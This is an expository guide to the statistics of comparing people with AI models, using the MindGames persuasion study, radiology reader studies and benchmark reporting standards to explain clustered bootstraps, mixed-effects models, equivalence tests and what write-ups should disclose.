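| At least some people can do it | Zeros don't matter, provided that the successes aren't luck |

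Moore and colleagues asked whether people have a planning theory of mind, and that question fits the second claim better than the first. A good check that participants understood the rules would probably have strengthened their finding that people beat o1-preview in the HIDDEN condition.

In REVEALED, the zeros helped o1-preview, which won 78% of its games while people won 22%, or about 44 of 199. To raise the human win rate to 78%, the researchers would have to discard 143 of the 155 games that people lost and keep every win, leaving 56 games. Inattention on that scale is hard to believe, so o1-preview's lead over the average participant who understood the rules is probably real.

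## Testing the difference between people and a model

The choice of test hardly matters in REVEALED, where o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. In HIDDEN, people led by only 11 points. A gap that small could come from luck, from which people took part, or from which stories they got, and the simplest test accounts only for luck.

### Two proportions

A test of two proportions requires the number of wins on each side. People won 59 of their 202 HIDDEN games. Moore and colleagues don't state how many o1-preview won, and different passages of their paper imply a success rate of 10%, 18% or 20%. But they report their test result, z = 2.75, which is enough to calculate the number of wins.

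A z-score is a difference divided by its standard error. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. Moore and colleagues compared *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. If o1-preview won 35 of its 200 games,

$$z = \frac{\ln\frac{59}{143} - \ln\frac{35}{165}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{59}+\frac{1}{143}+\frac{1}{35}+\frac{1}{165}}} = \frac{0.665}{0.242} = 2.75.$$

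With 34 wins, z would be 2.87, and with 36 it would be 2.62. A success rate of 10% would give 4.65, and 20% would give 2.13. So o1-preview very probably won 35 games, or 17.5%, assuming that differences between the stories had little effect on the published figure.

Comparing the percentages directly gives nearly the same answer. The difference is 11.7 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.292 \times 0.708}{202} + \frac{0.175 \times 0.825}{200}} = 4.2 \text{ points},$$

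so z is 2.80 and p is 0.005. If people and o1-preview were equally good, a gap this large would turn up about once in 200 experiments. That would be strong evidence if the 202 human games were independent, but they came from only about 63 people.

### Resampling whole participants

The *bootstrap* measures uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data and seeing how much the result changes. To allow for repeated trials, researchers should draw people instead of single games:

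1. Draw participants at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original group. Some people will come up twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the trials of everyone drawn, and calculate the human success rate.
3. Draw the model's trials in the same way, one at a time, and calculate its success rate.
4. Record the difference, and repeat the whole procedure about 10,000 times.

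The middle 95% of the recorded differences is a 95% confidence interval.

Take the invented group of 60 people who won 88 of 300 games, with 33 people at zero and six at five out of five. Suppose that a model wins 80 of 200 games on the same task, which puts it 10.7 points ahead. The two kinds of resampling would give approximately these intervals:

| What the researcher resamples | Human success rate | Model's lead |
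|---|---|---|
| Single games | 24% to 34% | 2 to 19 points |
| Whole people | 20% to 39% | −1 to 22 points |

The model's lead is significant in the first row but not in the second. The second row is the right one to use because a new experiment would recruit new people.

When people complete different numbers of trials, researchers also have to decide how to average success rates. Pooling all trials gives more weight to people who played more, while averaging each person's success rate gives everyone the same weight. The two averages can differ noticeably if people who are losing tend to stop early. The bootstrap works for either, but researchers should choose one before they see the results.

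A variant called the hierarchical bootstrap draws people first, then trials within each person. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, compared it with drawing whole people in simulations where each person wrote several texts. The hierarchical version was more accurate when people wrote a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when they wrote only a few. With about three games per person, as in MindGames, drawing whole people is probably better.

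### The mixed-effects model

The bootstrap above allows for differences between people but not between items. A *mixed-effects model* handles both at once. For participant *i* and item *j*, let *p* be the chance of success. The usual model is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 M_i + u_i + v_j, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2), \quad v_j \sim N(0, \sigma_v^2).$$

- The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. It is 0 at a 50% chance, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%.
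- β₀ is the log-odds for a person of average ability on an item of average difficulty.
- *M* is 1 for the AI system and 0 for a person, so β₁ is the difference between them, and the test is whether β₁ could be zero.
- *u* is the participant's *random intercept*, which is positive for someone better than average. The regression assumes that these values follow a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation, σ_u.
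- *v* is the same for items, and is positive for an easy one.

A fuller version of the regression adds a term *w*ⱼ*M*ᵢ, called a random slope, for items that suit the AI system better or worse than they suit people. Without this term, the regression assumes that an item that is easier than average for people is easier by the same amount for the system. If that is wrong, the standard error of β₁ will be too small for a claim about other items.

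Two comparisons of people and language models used the basic version. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) applied it to a "wug test", in which people and models inflect invented words. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to the interpretation of "if" sentences. In the second study, dropping either the participant intercepts or the item intercepts made the fit much worse (chi-squared values of 1,264 and 2,144, where about 4 would be significant), so ignoring either one would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

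The study of "if" sentences treated each language model as one participant. This is sensible for a claim about language models in general if there are enough of them, but it doesn't work with only one. The data can't separate a single model's random intercept from β₁, so the standard error of β₁ becomes at least as large as σ_u, and almost no difference would be significant. For a claim about o1-preview alone, only the people should have random intercepts, and β₁ should describe o1-preview.

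Perfect scores cause a different problem. In the wug test, the model Mistral got 100% in English, where people averaged 84.8%. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so an ordinary regression for that model alone would give a meaningless estimate with an enormous standard error. An exact test or a bootstrap that resamples people avoids this.

### The average person and the average success rate

β₀ describes a person with *u* = 0, who is in the middle of the distribution of ability. That person's success rate isn't the same as the average success rate. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit but success rates do, so when most people are near the floor, a very able person raises the average a lot and a very weak person can hardly lower it. The table shows the middle person's success rate when the average is 29%.

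| Spread of ability (σ_u) | Intraclass correlation ρ | Average success rate | Middle person's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 29% | 25% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 29% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 29% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 29% | 8% |

This can reverse a comparison's result. With a σ_u of 3, o1-preview's 17.5% is below the human average but above the middle person's 13%. β₁ would then be positive, and a researcher who read it as "the model beats people" would contradict one who compared the two averages, although each would be right about the quantity they used. Researchers who want to compare averages should use the fitted regression to predict the success rate of every kind of person, average these predictions, and compare the result with the model's score.

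The normal distribution also describes a split group poorly. In the earlier example, 36% of people win 80% of their games and the rest never win. The log-odds of never winning are minus infinity, so no normal distribution can include those people. A normal distribution that matches the population's average and its ρ of 0.72 has a σ_u of about 6. It puts 14% of people above a 95% success rate and another 15% between 20% and 80%, although the population has nobody in either range.

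A simple way to check the regression is to compare the numbers of people it predicts will have zero wins, one win and so on with the actual numbers. If they differ greatly, researchers can use a two-group model or go back to the bootstrap, which doesn't assume any particular distribution of ability.

### Few participants or few stories

All these methods estimate how much people or items vary, which is hard to estimate from only a few people or items. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this affects tests of language models. The problems in these tests come in related families, such as variants of one maths question or tasks from one software repository, much as trials come in groups from one person. A 95% interval should contain the true score in 95% of repetitions, and Qiu counted how often it did when the bootstrap resampled whole families.

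| Test | Families in the sample | Intervals that contain the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | 50 | 97% |
| 100 maths problems | 20 | 93% |
| 100 maths problems | 10 | 85% |
| 40 software tasks | 8 | 91% |
| 40 software tasks | 4 | 82% |
| 40 software tasks | 2 | 53% |
| 40 software tasks | 1 | 0% |

On the maths test, resampling families was still much better than ignoring them, which gave only 51% with ten families. On the software tasks, where families differ much less, ignoring them gave 83% even with a single family, for which resampling is useless. The best method was to take ρ from earlier data and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This gave between 93% and 98% on the maths test, and 94% or 95% on the software tasks even with a single repository. Researchers with ten participants could do the same with a ρ from a larger pilot on the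 same task, provided the pilot involved similar people.

Anglin's simulations also show that a small sample needs two corrections: reducing the number of trials to the effective number, and replacing the 1.96 with a larger value that depends on the number of people. That value is 2.26 for ten people, 2.78 for five and 4.30 for three. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian version of the clustered model for small tests. It combines the data with a prior assumption about how much the groups vary, which avoids estimating zero variation when the data happen to contain little. With very few groups, the answer depends noticeably on that prior.

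Five stories, as in MindGames, are too few for a strong claim about stories in general. Even if people beat a model on all five, the result wouldn't be significant at the 5% level, because if each side were equally likely to win any given story, one side or the other would win all five in 1 of 16 experiments. It seems better to show the result for each story and limit the claim to those five.

The usual large-sample formula for a confidence interval fails on the smallest cell in the Moore and colleagues follow-up. In Experiment 3, where human targets kept their own opinions, o3 won 17 of the 18 REVEALED games that remained after exclusions. The formula gives 94% ± 11 points, which puts the upper limit at an impossible 105%. The exact interval runs from 73% to 99.9%.

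Even that assumes the 18 games were independent. Each target could play up to five, so the games may have come from only a few people. If six targets had played three games each, and the correlation ρ between games with the same target were 0.5, the 18 games would provide as much information as nine independent ones. Eight wins out of nine are compatible with a true win rate as low as 52%. An analysis of games between two people needs a random intercept for each person, since some targets are easier to persuade than others.

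### Reworking the MindGames comparison

The 2025 analysis of MindGames used random intercepts for stories but not for participants, so it treated games played by the same person as no more alike than games played by different people.

The correction multiplies the variance of the human average by the design effect and leaves o1-preview's variance unchanged. The table assumes 59 wins out of 202 for people, 35 out of 200 for o1-preview and 11 out of 200 for o3. The third column allows for differences in how many games each person played, with a standard deviation of 1.5 games.

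| ρ among people | People vs o1-preview, 3.2 games each | People vs o1-preview, uneven games | People vs o3, uneven games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.06 | 4.5 |
| 0.72 | 2.02 | 1.88 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 1.71 | 3.6 |

With about 63 people, z has to exceed 2.00 for a difference to be significant. The human lead over o1-preview is significant at a ρ of 0.3 or 0.5, with p between about 0.02 and 0.04 instead of the published 0.006. It would be borderline or not significant in a group as sharply split as the invented one. The human lead over o3 is significant in every row.

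These figures assume that nobody played in both conditions, that o1-preview's games were independent of one another, and that the claim covers only these five stories. The true ρ is unknown, but anyone can calculate it from the public data. If o1-preview won 36 games instead of 35, its z-scores would fall by about 0.1.

In their follow-up, Moore and colleagues rightly added random intercepts for participants. But when comparing people with o3 in HIDDEN, they report a difference of −1.959 in log-odds and a z of −5.650, and a regression with no random effects gives exactly these numbers. The fitted variation between participants must have been zero or very close to it, which is hard to reconcile with data in which some people won every game and others won none. The software may have wrongly estimated this variation as zero, or the labels may not have linked each person's games. The conclusion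 about o3 holds either way, because it holds even if ρ is 1.

### "Not above chance" and "at chance"

Moore and colleagues also tested whether o1-preview beat the 10% chance baseline in HIDDEN, and found no significant difference (z = 1.50, p = 0.133). This is puzzling, because o1-preview won 35 of 200 games, and a player with a true success rate of 10% would do at least that well in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 200 games. A regression without random effects gives z = 3.47.

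The most likely explanation is that o1-preview did much better on some stories than on others. The published test included random intercepts for stories, so its standard error included the uncertainty in generalizing from five stories to stories in general. A standard deviation of about 0.7 in log-odds between stories would bring z down to 1.50. o1-preview's success rate would then typically range from about 8% on a harder story to 27% on an easier one.

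Both tests may be correct, because they test different claims. On these five stories, o1-preview very probably did better than 10%, but nobody can be confident that it would do so on a new story from the same source.

Variation between stories could also weaken the human lead. People's success seems to have varied little between stories, since a test without random effects almost exactly reproduces their published result against the baseline (8.48 instead of 8.47). If o1-preview's success did vary, including a random slope to account for this would lower the z for people against o1-preview to about 2, before any correction for repeated participants. With five stories, the threshold is about 2.8. We can therefore be less certain than the published p-value suggests that people beat o1-preview at persuading this program in general.

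A p-value of 0.133 means that we can't rule out that o1-preview played at chance, not that it did. The published z implies a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 28% for an average story. At the bottom of that range the model is close to blind disclosure, and at the top it is about as good as people. Moore and colleagues write that o1-preview mostly won by happening to disclose the right facts. The significance test doesn't support that idea, but the transcripts give it some support because the model asked so few questions.

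The case is stronger for o3. It won 5.5% of its games, with an exact interval of 2.8% to 9.6% if the games were independent. That interval includes the 7.5% expected from random disclosure at its best and ends below 10%, so the data support the claim that o3 was no better than chance. They don't clearly support the follow-up abstract's stronger claim that o3 performed "below chance", because the published test against 10% gave p = 0.078.

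### What radiologists do

Radiology researchers have worked with small groups of experts for decades. Doctors' time is expensive, they differ a lot in skill, and some scans are much harder than others. In a *multi-reader, multi-case* study, several doctors (the readers) each interpret the same cases, usually once with the software and once without it. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* lists such studies of products approved in Japan, with 10 to 44 readers and 60 to 354 cases.

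The standard analyses come from Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz in 1992 and from Obuchowski and Rockette in 1995. The second starts by calculating one accuracy score for each reader in each condition. The variation between these scores shows how much readers differ. But the scores also rise and fall together, because all the readers saw the same cases, so the method estimates those correlations and adds them to the uncertainty. If *r* readers and a program interpret the same cases, the variance of the gap between the readers' average and the program's score is approximately

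$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{r} + V_C,$$

where σ_R² is the variance between readers' true accuracy and *V*_C is the uncertainty due to the cases. More readers reduce the first term, but only more cases can bring the second close to zero. This is the same idea as a mixed-effects model with people and items. Its advantage is that it works with measures that belong to a whole set of cases, such as the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one.

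*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* shows why the first term matters. The study compared how well a program and three radiologists spotted a bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, and *sensitivity* is the share of sick patients correctly identified.

| | Specificity, radiologists unaided | Sensitivity, radiologists with the program's help |
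|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Radiologist 2 | 87.2% | 40.8% |
| Radiologist 3 | 89.0% | 51.0% |
| Radiologists' average | 77.1% | 47.6% |
| Program alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |

The study reports that the program's specificity was significantly higher than the radiologists' (p < 0.001). But two of the three radiologists scored above the program, and only the third's low score brought their average below it. If we treat the three as a sample of radiologists, the standard error of their average is 11 points, so the gap of 4.6 points is far from significant. In sensitivity, all three scored more than 30 points below the program, which gives p = 0.01 even with three readers, before allowing for the choice of cases.

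Average specificity rose by 15.9 points when the radiologists could use the program. About four fifths of that increase came from the same radiologist, radiologist 1, whose specificity rose by 37.6 points.

A program that scores each scan needs a threshold above which it reports disease, and the choice of threshold can determine whether the program appears to do better than human readers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compares how earlier studies chose their thresholds. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues set the threshold so that the program's specificity matched the readers' average. McKinney and colleagues used British data to choose thresholds at which the program should do at least as well as the readers, then tested them on separate American data. The second procedure is more convincing because a threshold fitted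 to the test cases can make a program look better than it would be on new patients.

### Showing that people and a model are equally good

A claim of parity needs its own test, because a small enough study will find no significant difference between almost any two groups. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, which pools ten studies, calls AI comparable to or slightly better than radiologists and cites largely overlapping confidence intervals. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of parity, because they can occur even when the difference is significant. For example, scores of 50% and 60%, each with a margin of ±6 points, have overlapping intervals, but the difference between them is 10 ± 8.5 points, which is significant. Very wide intervals can also overlap when the true scores are far apart.

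An *equivalence test* begins with a margin Δ, the largest difference that would make no practical difference. Researchers then run two one-sided tests, one to show that the model isn't worse than people by Δ or more, and one to show that it isn't better by Δ or more. If *d* is the observed difference and SE its standard error, both tests succeed at the 5% level when

$$d - 1.645\,\text{SE} > -\Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad d + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \Delta.$$

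In other words, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie between −Δ and Δ. A *non-inferiority test* needs only the first condition, so it suits the claim that a system is good enough to replace people.

In the HIDDEN condition of Experiment 3, o3 won 10 of 23 games and people won 21 of 57. The 7-point difference was far from significant (p = 0.582). Even if all the games were independent, its 90% interval runs from about −13 to +27 points, so the data can't show that the two win rates were within 10 points of each other, or even within 20.

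Moore and colleagues also describe people's performance in HIDDEN and REVEALED as similar. If ρ is 0.5, the 90% interval for the effect of revealing the target's mind runs from about −17 to +3 points. This interval is too wide to show that the conditions were equally hard, but it does show that the extra information probably didn't help people by more than about 3 points.

A system can be significantly worse than people and still pass a non-inferiority test if the difference is smaller than the margin. This may explain why *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* found AI non-inferior to radiologists on chest X-rays even though the radiologists were more accurate. The study compared eight commercial programs with 204 radiologists from 11 countries. Readers need to know the margin to judge such a result. Across all scan types, the AUROC was 0.87 for the AI and 0.96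 for the radiologists, a gap that many hospitals would not consider negligible.

A non-inferiority study can also show superiority if the data are strong enough. *Targeted biopsy with or without systematic biopsy in PI-RADS-stratified prostate biopsy*, a review, describes an international non-inferiority study of prostate scans in which the AI's AUROC of 0.91 was significantly higher than the radiologists' 0.86. The same review reports that AI found only 80% of individual tumours while radiologists found 93%, so parity or superiority on one measure doesn't establish it on another.

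Researchers should base the equivalence margin on how the system will be used, and they have to set it before they see the data. The margin applies only to the number they chose to compare, such as the group's average. In the split MindGames group, the average win rate is 29%, but nobody wins 29% of their games. Given enough trials, a model that wins 29% would still be equivalent to the group's average at any margin.

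Showing parity takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of the same size. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equal success rates are within 10 points of each other, the standard error of the difference must be about 3.4 points. With 1,000 model trials, five games per person and a ρ of 0.5, that requires about 164 people, compared with 147 for detecting a 10-point difference. A 5-point margin would require about 560 people, even with 10,000 model trials.

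## Reporting a comparison and reading one

The MindGames paper doesn't directly report some basic numbers behind its test of people against o1-preview in HIDDEN, such as how many games the model won. To check the test, readers have to reconstruct those numbers or download the data. Most readers see only the write-up, so it should contain enough to check the claim.

| What to report | What a reader can do with it |
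|---|---|
| Number of people | Find the widest likely margin of error, by counting each person once |
| How the researchers recruited them | Judge which population the score describes |
| Trials per person | Calculate the design effect for any assumed ρ, and how many zeros to expect from luck |
| Number of items, and who saw which | Judge whether the result extends to other items |
| Instructions, time, tools and pay | Compare them with what the model got, or repeat the experiment |
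| Exclusions, with numbers and reasons | Recalculate the baseline with those people put back |
| Individual results | Calculate ρ, the median and the share of people the model outperforms |
| Chosen statistic and its uncertainty | Check the arithmetic and compare the gap with chance |
| Model version, settings, harness and number of attempts | Rerun the model, and see whether both sides had the same number of tries |
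| Dates of both tests | See which models existed at the time |

Individual results are the most useful thing to report. Readers can recalculate almost every number in a comparison if they have a file with one row per trial that gives a code for the person, a code for the item, the order and the result. The file doesn't include who the people were or what they read before they started, so the write-up still has to describe both.

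*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), adds conflicts of interest to the list, since a developer that tests its own model has a stake in the result. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly isn't clearly better.

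### What published comparisons leave out

In an audit published in November 2026, Kang and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline. Another 28 (27.7%) gave a human score but not the number of participants. That leaves about one paper in five with the participant count a reader needs to estimate a margin of error. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution.

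Of the 47 human scores in these papers, 40 were above 70%, and benchmark designers often use such scores to argue that a test is worth having. Kang and colleagues point out that the gap they found is in documentation and doesn't prove that anyone tested people badly. The audit also covers only benchmarks in one software toolkit, as of January 2026.

Their own paper is an example of a full account. Of 188 people who passed the online screening, 8 didn't consent, 2 reported an eye condition or colour blindness, and 25 couldn't complete the step that fixed the size of the images. That left 153 who started. Of those, 33 didn't finish in time and 20 belonged to a pilot, so the main online study had 100. By coincidence, the final data also include 153 people in total, counting the laboratory group and the later extension. Without the breakdown, a reader would naturally assume that these were the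 same people.

### The STREAM standard

Human baselines matter a great deal in tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, because a score below that of human experts is a natural reason to call a model safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting such tests in the documents that developers publish with new models. The standard has three items on human baselines, each with a minimum and a fuller version.

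| Item | Minimum | For full credit, also |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Their number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Their results | Suitable summary statistics | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important difference from the model's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated them, time actually spent, and any problems |

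All of this has to appear in the developer's own document, even if someone else ran the human experiment. A developer without a human baseline should explain why it has none and offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts.

A reader can use the number of experts and the confidence interval around their mean score to estimate how much their scores vary. The sample text from McCaslin and colleagues describes 15 invented experts with a mean of 62% and a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. Half the width of that interval is 10.3 points. Dividing by 2.14, the t-value for 15 people, gives a standard error of 4.8 points, and multiplying that by √15 gives a standard deviation of about 19 points between experts. So a model that scored 70% would beat the average expert but probably not the best ones. This calculation works only if the interval treats each expert as one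 observation, which the write-up should make clear.

None of the three items requires individual results or the number of people excluded. A developer could therefore earn full credit for reporting a mean that isn't close to anyone's score, though a careful reader might suspect this from the wide interval.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the standard with three documents from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one document partly met 16 of the criteria, and at least one fully met eight. No document met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. (The paper counts 23 criteria in one place and 28 in another. The larger number seems to include alternatives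 that can't both apply, such as the items for tests with and without a human baseline.)

All three developers used a version of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Readers need both to make a comparison, but none of the three documents included both.

Reed and colleagues then added published expert scores to Google's results on six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The expert scores make the results far more informative, but the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini, in which they had to find every correct answer instead of one. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 35% and 44% on the harder one.

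The developers wrote these documents before the standard existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. All three assessors had also helped write the standard, though they sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the exercise on newer documents. The closest thing is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers on evidence up to June 3 and gave none of them more than a C+ for risk assessment. Those grades cover the quality of the testing as well as its reporting, so we can't tell from them whether developers now describe their human baselines better.

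The evidence about the model's side of comparisons is better. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. Even with a sound human baseline, the verdict can therefore depend on whose score for the model one uses.

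### Reading "the model scored 50%, humans 29%, n = 60"

Suppose a company reports that its model beat people by 21 points in a persuasion game, where each attempt ends in a win or a loss, and gives a sample size of 60. The 60 could be the number of people, of human attempts or of model attempts.

The people can't have made 60 attempts in all, because no whole number of wins would then give 29%. Seventeen wins would be 28% and 18 would be 30%.

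The company now adds that 60 people played five games each and won 88 of the 300. The margin of error on the human average is ±5 points if everyone is equally skilled and ±12 if each person always wins or always loses. The model's margin is still unknown. If it won 10 games out of 20, its true success rate could be from 27% to 73%, so it might be no better than people.

The model won 100 out of 200. Even with the widest margin of error for the humans, its lead is 21 ± 13 points, so it seems to beat the human average.

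The individual results come next, and they match those of the invented group of 60 described earlier. With that group's ρ of 0.61, the lead is 9 to 32 points. The median person never won, but 19 of the 60 people won at least three of their five games and so did better than the model. It is still accurate to call the model "better than the average person in this study", but not "better than people", because almost a third of them did better than it did.

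Then the company publishes the model's settings. The model had two attempts at each game, and a win on either counted, while people had one attempt. If each of the model's attempts had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the other, then

$$1-(1-p)^2 = 0.5, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1-\sqrt{0.5} = 29\%.$$

That equals the human score, so the second attempt could account for the model's entire lead. At the other extreme, the model might always win the same half of the games and always lose the rest, in which case a second attempt wouldn't help and its single-attempt score would also be 50%. The truth is probably in between, and only the separate results for each attempt can show where. The model won 80 of 200 games (40%) on its first attempt. This reduces its lead to 11 points, with an interval from −1 to 22, so the lead is no longer significant.

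The human score of 29% covers only people who understood the rules. Seventy-five people signed up, but 15 failed a planned quiz on the rules and never played. If those 15 had played five games each and lost them all, the human score would have been 88 wins in 375 games, or 23%. If they had won them all, it would have been 43%. The lower figure is more realistic, so the model's lead over everyone who signed up may be closer to 17 points than 11.

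Other details narrow the claim without changing any of the numbers. The participants were first-year students at one university and were paid the same whether they won or lost, so a reader can't calculate what older people or better-motivated students would have scored. The company tested the model in May 2025 with its extended reasoning switched off, so the result is little evidence of how the same model would perform with reasoning on.

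With all the details included, the claim reads: "In May 2025, with reasoning off and one attempt per game, the model won 40% of 200 games. Sixty students who had passed a quiz on the rules won 29% of 300 games, and 19 of them did better than the model. The difference between the averages could be due to chance."

### What fuller reporting costs

Individual results can identify people if the group is small. The 15 invented experts in the STREAM sample text include two virologists, five people with government or military experience and three who had served on oversight committees. If they were real, colleagues could probably recognise some of them. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by publishing scores under random codes and describing qualifications only for the group as a whole. Before the experiment begins, they should also ask participants for permission to release the data. More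 detailed records, such as eye-tracking recordings, need more care than a list of wins and losses.

Published test items can end up in a model's training data, which would make later scores meaningless, so ISED recommends holding back a large proportion of the items. That is a good reason to withhold the questions, but not the results. If each item's results are listed under a code number, readers can calculate how much the items vary without seeing the questions. Publishing one example question also exposes little of a private test, as Reed and colleagues point out, and readers can learn a lot about the test from it.

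Some details are dangerous to publish, such as questions about making weapons. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing these to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including its statement in the public document. Readers then have to trust that body, but that is better than relying only on the developer.

Expense is a stronger objection to running good experiments than to reporting them well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of governments and the European Union, calls for "statistically robust" human baselines but accepts that evaluators have to weigh thoroughness against cost. Recruiting more participants costs money, but researchers can report how many took part at no extra expense, since they already know the number from paying them.

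Preparing data and filling in forms takes time, and Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have seldom adopted documentation they have to complete by hand. Their own system extracts what it can from existing sources, but it can't extract the number of participants from a paper that doesn't report it.

Sharing data also exposes mistakes. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, cite evidence that about a quarter of articles in fields that require shared data and code contain non-trivial coding errors. They also cite evidence that journals with such requirements publish more reproducible results, though those journals may attract more careful authors.

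One set of guidelines for trials of people working with AI distinguishes four levels of openness: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the materials, having an independent party verify them, and having others replicate the findings. A team that can't share its data can still meet the first level.

### How a comparison ages

Human scores change slowly, while a leading model may be out of date within months. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined papers from 2022 to early 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full stated when the test took place. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, which can easily decide a comparison.

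Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. For most papers, they had to estimate the test date. Among the 746 papers that stated the test date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was 3.5 points, so the typical lag may be smaller than 10.45 points.

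A conclusion drawn from an old model may still be right. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that a newer model might fail in the same way, and in HIDDEN, o3 did even worse than its predecessor. The remedy is to report the model's version, settings and date, and to test again when a better model appears. Gringras and Salahshoor's 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, is meant to encourage such reporting.

The second test doesn't have to include new people, as Moore and colleagues showed with o3. Reusing human data works if the new model gets the same items under comparable conditions and hasn't seen them in training. Individual results make the data even more useful, because later researchers can choose a different statistic without testing anyone again.

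Human data should be dated too, because online volunteers today may have an AI system open in another window, and a game that was unfamiliar in 2024 may not remain unfamiliar. The HIDDEN scores of the paid volunteers in MindGames and of the September 2024 version of o1-preview won't change, but the claim "People are better than AI at MindGames" could become false with the next model tested.
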